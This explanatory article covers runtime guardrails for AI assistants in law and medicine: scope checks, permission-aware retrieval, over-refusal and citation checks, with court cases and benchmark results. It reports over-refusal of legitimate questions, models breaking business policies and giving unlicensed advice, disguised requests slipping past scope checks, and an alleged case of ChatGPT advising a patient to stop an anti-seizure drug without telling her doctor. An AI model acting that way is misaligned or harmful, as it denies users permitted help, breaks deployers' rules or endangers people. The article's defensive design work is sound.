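# Guardrails for deployed AI assistants: access checks, confidentiality filters, unsupported-claim detection and citation requirements

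## What runtime guardrails are and where they sit in an assistant

A runtime guardrail is software that inspects what goes into or comes out of an AI assistant while it is running, and returns a decision to let it pass, block it, or do something in between. The assistant is a language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) connected to a store of documents and sometimes to tools that let it send an email or change a record. The guardrail, or check, is a separate component that may read a user's question, a retrieved document, a draft answer or a proposed action, but does not write the answer. The deployer, the organisation that provides the assistant to users, chooses the checks and is responsible for what they let through.

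Deployers in law, finance and medicine have several reasons to want runtime guardrails. The assistant should not answer some questions, and not every user has the right to read every document. A fluent answer can also reveal confidential information or make a claim that no source supports.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy excluded claims after travel, and the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the page setting out that policy. Moffatt flew, applied in time and got no refund. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found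 negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline had a legal duty to take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Rivers found that it had not done so. He did not specify what would have been enough. A program that compared the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to, much as a citation check does, would probably have caught the contradiction.

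The case is a weak precedent. National Magazine, a Canadian legal periodical, remarked that small claims court is probably not where the rules on AI and corporate liability will be written. But larger courts have since ruled similarly. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, because it considered them Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). An overview had wrongly described the claimant, a publishing house, as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The court granted an interim injunction, and Google has said it will appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). A judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm holds companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers,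 and the German trade article *KI-Chatbots* (2026) warns insurance brokers that it applies to them too.

### One request, step by step

Most assistants in these fields use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They fetch passages from a document store and give them to the model to answer from. The store holds each document as a set of passages called chunks, each retrieved as one unit.

The user signs in, which identifies them to the software, and types a question. A search program then picks out the chunks that best match the question. The software combines the chunks, the question and the deployer's standing instructions into a prompt, from which the model generates a draft. If the task is only to answer, the software sends the draft to the user. If the assistant has tools, the model may instead propose an action by naming a tool and its arguments, such as an email tool with a recipient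 and text, and the software carries it out. Checks can run between any two consecutive steps.

| Step | What a check can inspect | Checks that run there |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user, take the question | Identity, question | Sign-in; whether the assistant may answer this question for this user |
| Retrieve chunks | Each chunk and its permissions | Whether this user may read it |
| Generate a draft | The finished draft | Confidential content; support for claims; citations |
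| Deliver the answer | The draft and earlier verdicts | Approval by a person, where the rules require it |
| Act | Tool, arguments, result | Permission for the action; approval; inspection of the result |

Commercial products divide the route in slightly different ways. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the open-source NeMo Guardrails library, lists checks on input, retrieved chunks, dialogue, tool execution and output, and notes that input and output checks are the most common. Microsoft's Foundry service supports checks at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points exist only for agents, meaning assistants that call tools. Microsoft's groundedness check, which tests whether an answer is supported by its sources, works for plain models but not yet for agents. A deployer can still add it to an agent's guardrail, but it will have no effect.

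A check's position determines what it can prevent. If a forbidden chunk never enters the prompt, the model cannot repeat it. Checking the draft answer is harder because the check has to recognise the same material after the model has paraphrased it, but this is the last chance to stop an answer that went wrong for any reason. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for production systems, treats the output check as a barrier that can hold even when an attacker has already influenced the assistant.

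Guardrails need to check actions before they run, because a later block cannot undo an email that has already been sent. For high-impact tools, the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes verifying that the tool is authorised, that the user intended the action, that the arguments are well formed, that sensitive fields come from trusted sources and that the action breaks no policy. These checks work only on actions that go through them, and Toyoda, Leung and U point out in *guardscope* (2026) that some actions take routes that bypass them.

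### Why training and instructions do not replace checks

A deployer can also influence an assistant by choosing a model trained to behave well, or by writing rules into the prompt, such as an instruction never to discuss another client's affairs. These methods change what the model is likely to produce, but they don't stop forbidden text from being sent if the model generates it anyway. *AgentTrust* (2026) accordingly presents its external verifier as an addition to safety training, meant to catch the mistakes a trained model still makes.

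How many mistakes remain depends on the model and the rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks in simulated business systems with rules like a cap on transfers or a ban on opening other people's records. Half the test episodes contained requests meant to cause a violation. When the model had not seen the rules, violating actions went through in over 98% of those episodes. With the rules in its prompt, the figure fell to 14.8% on one test set and 13.2% on another. The model also refused about 9% of the legitimate requests.

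Instructions do not always help, either. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that planned responses to 200 computer-security incidents, with and without the same policy text. The text lowered GPT-5.2's violations by a barely detectable amount and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by a lot. All the violations involved steps that needed someone's approval. A program that enforced the policy by removing such steps from the finished plans reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the plans covered. Both models now have successors, which may well follow the text better, but a deployer who switches models would have to measure the text's effect again.

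Sometimes a model breaks a rule because it lacks a fact, and better obedience would not help. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three innocuously named files is a headcount document that the personnel department has stored there and restricted to its own staff and management. The file listing does not show the restriction. Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this kind and tested five models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 families on them without giving the models any policy information. Each model committed the violation in 54 to 59 cases. The restriction was in the company's records, so only a component with access to those records could have applied it.

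### Fixed rules and statistical checks

Guardrail checks are either fixed rules or statistical checks. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict for the same input. In a permission lookup, for example, the software checks whether the user is on the document's access control list, which records the users and groups allowed to open it. A statistical check makes an estimate and has some error rate. It may be a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to apply a written rule or rubric to a text.

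Computer security has an old standard for fixed guardrails, called the "reference monitor". By Anderson's criteria, cited in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Saha et al., 2026), a reference monitor runs on every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. A permission lookup can meet all three criteria. An LLM judge can run on every access, but nobody can verify a model with billions of parameters the way an engineer verifies a page of code.

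A fixed rule can be consistent and still be wrong. A search pattern for account numbers, for example, will flag certain order numbers every time. A permission lookup is reliable because the list it reads defines who has permission, whereas the pattern only approximates what is confidential. Wu and Gong compared a data loss prevention (DLP) filter, which looks for sensitive content in outgoing text, with a rule checker that could consult a full record of the company's people, documents and restrictions. Judged against human-reviewed labels, the filter was right 68.8% of the time and the rule checker 93.0%. The conditions favoured the rule checker, since Wu and Gong had built the record themselves and it held the facts the rules needed. Real companies keep such facts in several systems, and some policies exist only as prose.

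Shang and colleagues recommend coded rules where they exist and the necessary facts are available before the action. They train a model to judge the rest from the policy's text. In practice, deployers combine the two, starting with the rules, which take little compute. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a system that applies keyword and pattern rules, then checks for similarity to known bad examples, then looks up approvals and evidence. The system calls a language model only for cases that are still ambiguous.

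### What a check can return

A guardrail can allow content or an action, block it, redact it (remove the offending part and pass the rest), send the draft back to the model for revision, or refer the matter to a person. Few products offer all five options. Microsoft's guardrails can annotate content with or without blocking it, but for agents they can only block. Wu and Gong's checker can ask for clarification. ElephantBroker can hold an action until a supervisor approves it or the assistant supplies evidence. Saha and colleagues found that, in the published descriptions they read, an action usually either proceeds or raises an alert and waits for a human.

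A guardrail's warning offers protection only if something acts on it. Shang and colleagues used a five-level scale from pass to block, on which only the top level stopped an action. One untrained model, Qwen3-14B, flagged 96.7% of violating actions at the middle level or above, yet violations went through in 19.6% of the episodes that contained them. Most of the flags were evidently below the blocking level.

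### Counting the errors

A statistical check can let through an unacceptable request or answer (a miss) or stop an acceptable one (a false block). After training, Shang and colleagues' own guard, also built on Qwen3-14B, missed about 8% of violating episodes and wrongly blocked 6 to 7.5% of legitimate ones. Suppose a check with a miss rate of 8% and a false-block rate of 7% runs on 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unacceptable. That share is invented, but not unreasonable for an office of professionals.

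| | Check stops it | Check lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (100) | 92 | 8 (misses) |
| Acceptable (9,900) | 693 (false blocks) | 9,207 |

Recall is the share of real problems that the check flags, here 92 of 100, or 92%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, here 92 of 785, or about 12%, so about seven in eight users whom the check stops have done nothing wrong. Shang and colleagues' test sets, like many others, contain equal numbers of violating and legitimate episodes, and the same check would have a precision of 93% on that mix. A precision figure therefore means little unless the share of bad requests is also given.

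Deployers can usually trade missed violations against false blocks by choosing a different model or moving a threshold. In the same tests, PolicyGuard-4B, a small model specialised in policy checks, wrongly blocked only 2.8% of legitimate episodes but missed violations in 32.5% of the others. That is a higher miss rate than Claude Sonnet 5 had with the rules in its prompt and no guard. Microsoft's Phi-4 missed 15.0% and blocked 28.4% of legitimate episodes, which few offices would tolerate for long.

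### A law firm's assistant

Suppose a commercial law firm runs an assistant that answers questions using the firm's document store and a database of court decisions, and that can draft and send emails. A junior lawyer asks it whether a client can end its supply contract early.

The client is a bakery chain, fourteen months into a three-year contract with a flour supplier that keeps delivering late. Its file contains the signed contract, a later amendment that changed the notice period, and letters about the late deliveries. The same document store holds the file of another client, which settled a dispute with the same supplier on confidential terms. The junior lawyer does not work on that matter and has no right to see the file. Under the firm's rules, a partner must approve any advice before it goes to a client. If the bakery ends the contract without a right to do so, it will be in breach.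 The junior lawyer has a call with the bakery that afternoon.

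## Deciding whether the assistant may answer the question

The junior lawyer may ask the firm's assistant whether the bakery can end its supply contract early. But if the bakery's owner asked a chatbot on the firm's public website the same question, an answer would give legal advice to a member of the public with no lawyer involved, which most US states forbid. Before an assistant answers a question, the software therefore has to check who is asking, for what purpose and in which jurisdiction, as well as how the question is worded.

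The assistant should decide whether it may answer before it looks at any evidence. It could have the contract, the amendment and every relevant judgment and still not be permitted to advise the owner. A later check decides whether to decline because evidence is missing. The user's role should come from the sign-in, since anyone can type that they are a lawyer. The user's purpose is harder to establish, though an open client file is a fair sign of it. The assistant can easily ask for the jurisdiction, which it might otherwise guess wrongly. In July 2026 researchers asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, and its answer began by assuming that the user was in California.

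### Information and advice

That example comes from *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), a study of the American rules against unauthorised practice of law. Under these rules, anyone may give general legal information, such as "A buyer can often terminate after a serious breach", but only a licensed attorney may give advice that applies the law to a particular person's situation, such as "Your supplier's late deliveries are a serious breach, so you can terminate". Each state sets its own limits, and the prohibition usually extends to drafting court papers for someone else.

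Real questions are harder to sort. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) classified 3,847 user queries to GPT-4 and found that 65% sought information and 35% sought advice on what to do next, so a deployer that refused every request for advice would have turned away over a third of the queries. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guardrail models, has a policy that allows an assistant to explain how to file paperwork but not to give guidance specific to someone's circumstances. A tenant who describes an eviction notice and asks which form to file is asking for both kinds of help.

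To measure how often chatbots give legal advice, Escher and colleagues collected 65 court decisions about people accused of practising law without a licence. They turned each into a first-person account of the client's problem, followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had ruled on. They put these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and used an LLM judge to label the 26,910 responses. The LLM judge classified 58.4% of the responses as legal advice, and the rate for individual models ranged from 20.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 88.5% (DeepSeek R1). The models were tested without the safeguards that a deployer may add.

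Newer models gave more legal advice. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave it 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic rewrote the document that sets out how its models should behave. In the 2023 version, Anthropic told the model to avoid the impression of giving specific legal advice, while in the 2026 version it compares the model to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. The models also differ in other ways, so the rewrite may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a deployer that relies on the model's own caution could lose much of it in a routine upgrade.

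### Lawsuits over chatbots' advice

No court has decided whether a general-purpose chatbot can practise law. The closest case is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which an insurer filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim. When she later asked about reopening it, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT said that she had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The filings included a fabricated citation.

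Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and abetting abuse of the courts. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person. It also argues that users are responsible for misuse, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Nippon replies that companies are responsible for the tools they make. Kalish points out that Nippon sued under an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals and did not invoke a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services. A win for OpenAI might therefore settle little for other companies. The case was still pending in October.

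Similar suits have been filed over medical advice. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in California. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* summarises the alleged wrong as effectively practising medicine without a licence. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports the complaint's allegations that a plan from GPT-4o took Wan's daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days, and that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February. OpenAI says she used a version it has since retired, and no court has tested the allegations.

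The drug's US label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. A check that only compared the length of the alleged plan with the label might have passed the plan. A scope check could have stopped the request for a simpler reason, which is that it asked for a treatment decision about one patient.

### New York's bill and other state laws

New York Senate Bill S7263 would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive" response that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it, and would let users sue for damages. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes the bill as it stood in March 2026.

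The Senate narrowed the bill on 26 May. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) now forbids an operator to knowingly permit a chatbot to impersonate a licensed practitioner in a way that would be illegal for a person. It drops the private lawsuits and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day. It also protects an operator when a user deliberately circumvents its terms of service or safeguards, which gives deployers a reason to have effective safeguards. The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that on 5 June the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee, where it remains, and that the Assembly's version reached its third reading on 1 June.

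Most states that have acted chose narrower restrictions. The law firm Dechert, writing before the amendment, lists Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee as restricting AI in mental and behavioural health services. A pending New Hampshire bill would cover every licensed profession without letting users sue, and a broad Virginia bill failed to get out of committee. Older consumer law also applies. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a service that "operates like a human lawyer", to stop making such claims and pay $193,000.

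The argument for these rules is that licensing protects people who cannot judge the advice they get. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argues that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient sick faces criminal charges, and that companies whose chatbots invent medical licence numbers should not escape liability. Chatbot users also lack the protection that a lawyer's clients have, since a negligent lawyer can lose their licence or have to pay for malpractice.

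Escher and colleagues found some evidence of harm when they asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each. In the foreclosure cases, users asked how to stop a forced sale of their home, and several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney objected that the models had not established whether a delay would help the owner. The immigration attorney found lists of documents so incomplete that the authorities might reject the application. There were only four reviewers, and attorneys have an interest in the outcome, but another attorney could check the specific faults they identified.

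In Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), the law professor Oliver Roberts objected that the original bill never defined "substantive" and left courts to imagine that the chatbot was a person. He argued that companies would disable anything close to legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers the most. He also objected that the bill treated public chatbots and lawyers' research tools alike. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but shared some of his concerns. It warned of uncertain compliance and a chilling effect on legitimate uses, and urged the legislature to proceed one profession at a time.

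The amendment removes the word "substantive" but keeps the imaginary person. It also leaves more room for general information, so the objection about access is somewhat weaker against this bill, though it still applies to laws that restrict advice as such. Earlier research that Escher and colleagues cite found that lawyers file more complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and no help at all, and the evidence so far doesn't show which is better.

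### Why a disclaimer may not be enough

The simplest safeguard is a disclaimer that the assistant is not a lawyer, and in some places it might work. After a federal court ruled in 1999 that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer had practised law, the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a disclaimer. But Escher and colleagues note that courts usually look at what was done for the client, whatever the medium, and under both versions of S7263, telling users that they are talking to a machine is no defence for operators. Air Canada lost its case even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

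A disclaimer also doesn't remove the advice from the response. In the audit, 81.0% of responses referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid organisation and 58.4% contained legal advice, so at least 39% did both. A user who has just read which form to file and when may see little need to follow the referral.

Lawmakers have struggled even to require warnings. In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a separate bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users of possible inaccuracy. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Hochul was concerned the bill would cover artistic work and might violate free-speech protections.

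### From a policy to a decision table

A deployer has to turn this unsettled law into rules that software can apply. One way is a decision table with a row for each kind of request and a column for each kind of user. The law firm's table might look like this for its public chatbot and its internal assistant.

| Request | Visitor to the public website | Lawyer signed in to the firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|
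| General information: "What is a notice period?" | Answer | Answer |
| Advice on a particular case: "Can we end this contract early?" | General answer and a referral | Answer, for the lawyer to assess |
| Work reserved to a professional: "Write the termination letter" | Decline and refer | Draft, with a partner's approval before it goes out |
| Jurisdiction unclear and relevant | Ask | Read it from the client's file, or ask |
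| Outside the assistant's purpose: "How do I taper my medication?" | Decline and refer | Decline and refer |

The firm would need a version of the table for each jurisdiction it works in, and someone responsible for updating it when the law changes. Most of the effort goes into examples, because two careful people will apply a category like "advice on a particular case" differently until they have argued over a few dozen real questions.

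Some requests fall into several rows. The bakery's owner might ask what a notice period is, whether late deliveries shorten it and how to word the letter. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated requests that fell under several company policies for 30 simulated organisations, and specified what each answer had to provide and avoid. The error rate across nine models was 33.1%. A deployer can set the check to apply the strictest row, which is simple but denies the owner even a dictionary definition. Splitting the request and deciding on each part is more useful, but gives the check more chances to make a mistake.

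### Applying the table with a classifier or a judge

A fixed rule is enough to look up the user's role, but deciding which row a question belongs to takes a classifier or an LLM judge. Escher and colleagues compared these two methods, though on finished responses rather than incoming questions. Labelling everything by hand would have taken them almost 31 weeks. Instead, they trained a classifier (XLM-RoBERTa large, a language model from 2020) on examples they had labelled, and separately prompted Qwen3.8-27B with the conversation and a written rubric.

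They tested both on 102 responses that two of the researchers had labelled independently. The judge scored 0.84 and the classifier 0.77 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to advice and non-advice. The two researchers agreed with each other more than with the judge (0.78 versus about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A deployer's judge will probably do worse, because the researchers had written a rubric for each of the 195 requests, whereas a deployer doesn't know the next question and has to rely on general rules.

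The judge's main advantage is that it can follow a changing policy. If New York passes S7263, the firm can edit the judge's instructions and rerun its tests the same day, whereas a classifier trained on the old policy needs new labels and retraining. When the policy is stable and many questions are similar, a classifier is cheaper and faster, and its verdicts don't depend on the wording of a prompt. A deployer could use the classifier for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a judge. For questions on which the researchers themselves disagreed, there is no right answer, so the deployer has to choose which kind of error it prefers.

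Long conversations are difficult for both. The bakery's owner might start by asking what a serious breach is, go on to describe four late deliveries and finish with "so what should I send them?" The last message doesn't mention law, so a check that reads only that message can miss the request for legal advice. The check has to read the earlier turns, or at least record that the user has described a case of their own. It should also read the draft answer, because a model can reply to a general question with specific advice.

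The models' own caution also declines after the first response. In the audit, 22 of the 23 models referred users to a lawyer less often in their second response than in their first, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. The referral rate did not change significantly from the second response to the third. When the prompt included the user's location, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often.

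### Missed requests and over-refusal

A strict scope check turns away people it should serve, a fault that researchers call over-refusal. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured both over-refusal and the opposite error, answering out-of-scope questions. They gave each model instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a medical scheduler, with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour and a standard reply for anything out of scope. Three people had agreed that each in-scope question belonged to the assistant's job. The out-of-scope questions came from academic exams. The researchers asked these first in plain form and then after another model had rewritten each one to look like part of the assistant's work.

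The table gives the error rates in English for six of the models, all released in 2025 or earlier.

| Model | In-scope questions refused (false blocks) | Plain out-of-scope questions missed | Disguised out-of-scope questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.7% | 19.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26.3% | 5.8% | 81.8% |
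| Mistral 24B | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 32.8% | 64.9% | 59.1% |

On average, Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B missed 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives 70.72% for disguised questions, but that is the increase over the plain ones. Mistral handled disguised questions best but refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. In an office with 9,900 acceptable requests, Mistral would refuse about 2,660 and Qwen-3 235B roughly 94. Phi-4-mini did badly on all three measures, which shows that a model can refuse many legitimate questions and still miss many that it should refuse.

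These figures are for models that enforce a policy given in their prompt. A separate check could do better, but it would face the same disguised requests. The exam questions are also easier to recognise as out of scope than a request on the border between legal information and legal advice. Prompting helped somewhat. Lei and colleagues added text that directed the model back to its policy, and reported an improvement of 41% for Llama-3.3 70B. Newer models may need fewer reminders, though Claude Sonnet 5 also refused some legitimate requests in Shang and colleagues' tests.

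### Answers short of refusal

An assistant that is not allowed to answer a request fully should often give a partial answer instead of refusing. The public chatbot can tell the bakery's owner how termination clauses usually work, that an amendment may have changed the notice period, and that ending a contract without the right to do so is itself a breach. This information doesn't apply the law to the owner's case, but it may keep the owner from sending a termination letter too soon.

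The response should include a referral. Because models drop referrals as a conversation goes on, the software can use a fixed rule to add one whenever the table requires one. The referral should name a source of help, such as a legal aid office or the state bar's directory, and for the firm's own clients it could name their lawyer. The approval check covers passing the question to a colleague inside the firm. The attorneys in the audit approved of responses that encouraged users to seek help and listed resources.

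Clarifying questions need more care. On the public site, the chatbot can ask which state the owner is in and whether the bakery already has a lawyer, since the answers help it choose a row of the table. It should not collect the details of the dispute. Gathering more facts brings it closer to giving advice, and the user may have no legal protection for what they type. The immigration attorney criticised an OpenAI model for asking about overstayed visas and arrest history, which a user could regret disclosing.

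The firm's assistant should instead ask the junior lawyer for missing facts, because the attorneys' most common complaint was that chatbots answered without them. The file contains letters about the late deliveries, but it may not show whether someone at the bakery agreed by phone to accept the deliveries late.

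## Limiting answers to data the user may see

Once the firm's assistant has established that it may answer the junior lawyer, the search program ranks chunks by how closely they match the question, regardless of who is asking. A question about ending a contract with this flour supplier closely matches the other client's confidential settlement with the same supplier, so the search could return it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the gap between relevance and authorisation. They propose returning a chunk only if it scores high enough and a permission rule allows this user to read it. The software has to apply that rule before it builds the prompt.

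### Carrying the user's identity to the search

When the junior lawyer signs in, the software receives a token, a signed digital record that identifies the user to other programs. The assistant also has its own credentials, which often give broad access because it serves everyone in the firm. If it searches with them, every user effectively gets the assistant's access rights.

Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, requires two credentials when it enforces document permissions, a feature still in preview. One shows that the application may use the index, and the other, a token, identifies the user. In preview versions from May and August 2025, a query without the user's token could return every document, so one omission in an application's code could have exposed the whole store. Since November 2025, such a query returns only documents that are open to everyone. If the service cannot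 check permissions, for instance because the directory of group memberships is down, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list.

Tools also need access checks. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents call tools with the agent's credentials, which may reach data the user has no right to see. If the firm's assistant can query the billing system, it should use the junior lawyer's rights. The check should also run on the deployer's server. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a filter that the user's application had to call leaked nothing, but someone who tampered with that application could have called the unfiltered search instead.

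### Copying access control lists to chunks

In SharePoint, Microsoft's document system, a file usually inherits its permissions from the folder, library or site that contains it, but any level can replace the inherited permissions with its own. A search index doesn't include these permissions unless the deployer copies them in. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how Microsoft engineers did this for a customer with highly sensitive files. An ingestion program reads each document and its permissions, and works out who may open it, including through inheritance. It converts those users and groups to permanent identifiers and stores them with every chunk of the document. When someone searches, the software filters for chunks whose list includes the identifier of that user or one of their groups.

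In the law firm, every chunk of the bakery's amendment would carry the identifier of the team working on the bakery's matter. The junior lawyer belongs to that team, so the search can return the amendment. The settlement's chunks carry a different team's identifier.

Microsoft's engineers chose permanent identifiers because names and email addresses change. Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, instead uses the user's email address to look up their groups in the data it collected from SharePoint. A deployer that uses email addresses should avoid giving a former employee's address to a new one, who might otherwise inherit the old permissions. Bedrock also finds any groups that contain the user's groups. Without that step, a lawyer who belongs to the bakery team only through their department would not see the file.

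Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file but only 32 for a file in Azure's Data Lake Storage, and Microsoft warns that the service might not enforce entries beyond these limits.

### Role-based and attribute-based rules

Role-based access control gives each role a set of access rights and assigns people to roles. In a hospital, physicians might be allowed to read clinical notes and administrators to read billing records. Someone who holds both roles may read both. This works well when a few roles can describe the whole organisation. In a law firm, "associate" is too broad a role because associates may read only the files of matters they work on. If the firm created a role for each matter, it would soon have thousands of roles.

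Attribute-based access control compares facts about the user with facts about the document. A single rule, "permit if the document's matter number is on the user's list of matters", covers every client. Arceo and Narsing's open-source system, OGX, by default lets people read what they own or what matches their roles, teams or projects, and denies access to everything else. It allowed or denied access correctly in all 48 cases of a test they constructed. However, the rules work reliably only if the attributes are correct. If someone scans a letter and types the wrong matter number, the search will show it to the wrong team.

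Law firms also need rules that forbid access. A lawyer who used to represent the flour supplier must not see the bakery's file, even if a colleague adds them to a group that can read it. Azure's permission filter lets a user read a document if any of their identifiers, groups or storage permissions matches, so a firm using a filter like this has to remove the lawyer from every group that grants access.

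### Updating revoked rights

A copied access list can go out of date. If the firm takes the junior lawyer off the bakery's matter at noon and the ingestion program next runs at midnight, the assistant can keep quoting the file to the lawyer for twelve hours. The Microsoft engineers' customer accepted such a delay. The engineers suggest running the program more often for sensitive material, or having SharePoint trigger an update when permissions change.

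How long the delay lasts depends on which part of the permission changed. Azure AI Search looks up the user's groups at query time, so removing a lawyer from a group can take effect without re-indexing any documents. Removing a group's access to a document takes effect only after the index is updated. Since a preview release in May 2026, each successful run of Microsoft's indexing program has picked up changes to files with their own permissions. Bedrock looks up groups in data it has already collected, so both kinds of change may be delayed.

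A deployer can avoid the copy by querying SharePoint directly, which Microsoft offers as an alternative to indexing. SharePoint then applies its own current permissions. As a compromise, the deployer can search the index but check the ten or so chunks it returns against the live permissions before building the prompt. This adds a few lookups per question and prevents an outdated list from exposing a document, but the search will still miss documents that the user has only just gained the right to read.

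### Filtering after the search or inside it

The search program can rank the whole store and then discard forbidden results, or it can exclude forbidden chunks while it searches. Suppose the junior lawyer may read 2% of the firm's store, and that permission to read a chunk is independent of its search rank. Each of the top 10 results then has a 98% chance of being forbidden, so all ten would be forbidden in about 82% of searches (0.98¹⁰). In those searches, filtering after ranking would leave the model with nothing to answer from, even if the store contained a permitted chunk with the answer.

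Increasing the number of results fetched to 500 would yield ten permitted chunks per search on average, though nearly half of searches would still yield fewer than ten. These figures assume that access rights and rank are independent, which is rarely true in practice. Lawyers mostly ask about their own matters, so the files they can read tend to rank high. But a firm that handles many similar disputes will have many closely matching files that a given lawyer isn't allowed to read.

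Arceo and Narsing measured both leakage and lost results, using synthetic data in which different tenants (customers or departments that share a system) had very similar documents. Without a permission filter, the search leaked data on 52% of queries. Filtering the search results afterwards stopped the leaks but lost most of the useful results as the store grew. The table shows Recall@5, the share of the correct chunks that appeared among the first five results, when the search fetched five times as many candidates as it needed.

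| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 when filtering after the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

At 50,000 chunks, the search found one in 500 of the passages it should have found. Arceo and Narsing report recall of 1.000 at every size when the database applies the filter during the search. Real documents usually differ from one another more than their synthetic ones do, so a real store would probably lose fewer results, but a firm that tested its assistant on a hundred documents would not notice the problem.

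A separate experiment used 300 documents created for finance, engineering and legal departments, and 300 queries in which a user from one department looked for another's documents. Without the filter, 98 to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden chunk. With it, none did, although a test of 300 queries cannot rule out leaks entirely. The filter added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds. The model, GPT-4o mini, is long out of date, but that hardly affects the result because the filter acts before the model receives anything.

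Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, tested what happens when the filter has bugs. They stored 50,000 documents for 20 tenants in a PostgreSQL database and compared two designs. In the split design, the software searched one table, looked up the results' details in another and filtered them in the application's code. In the unified design, a single database query did all three steps. With simulated bugs in the application's filter, the split design leaked data on 0.2% of 1,000 queries, while the unified design leaked none. The unified design was also faster for searches restricted by tenant and category, with a median time of 0.46 milliseconds compared with 1.77 for the split design.

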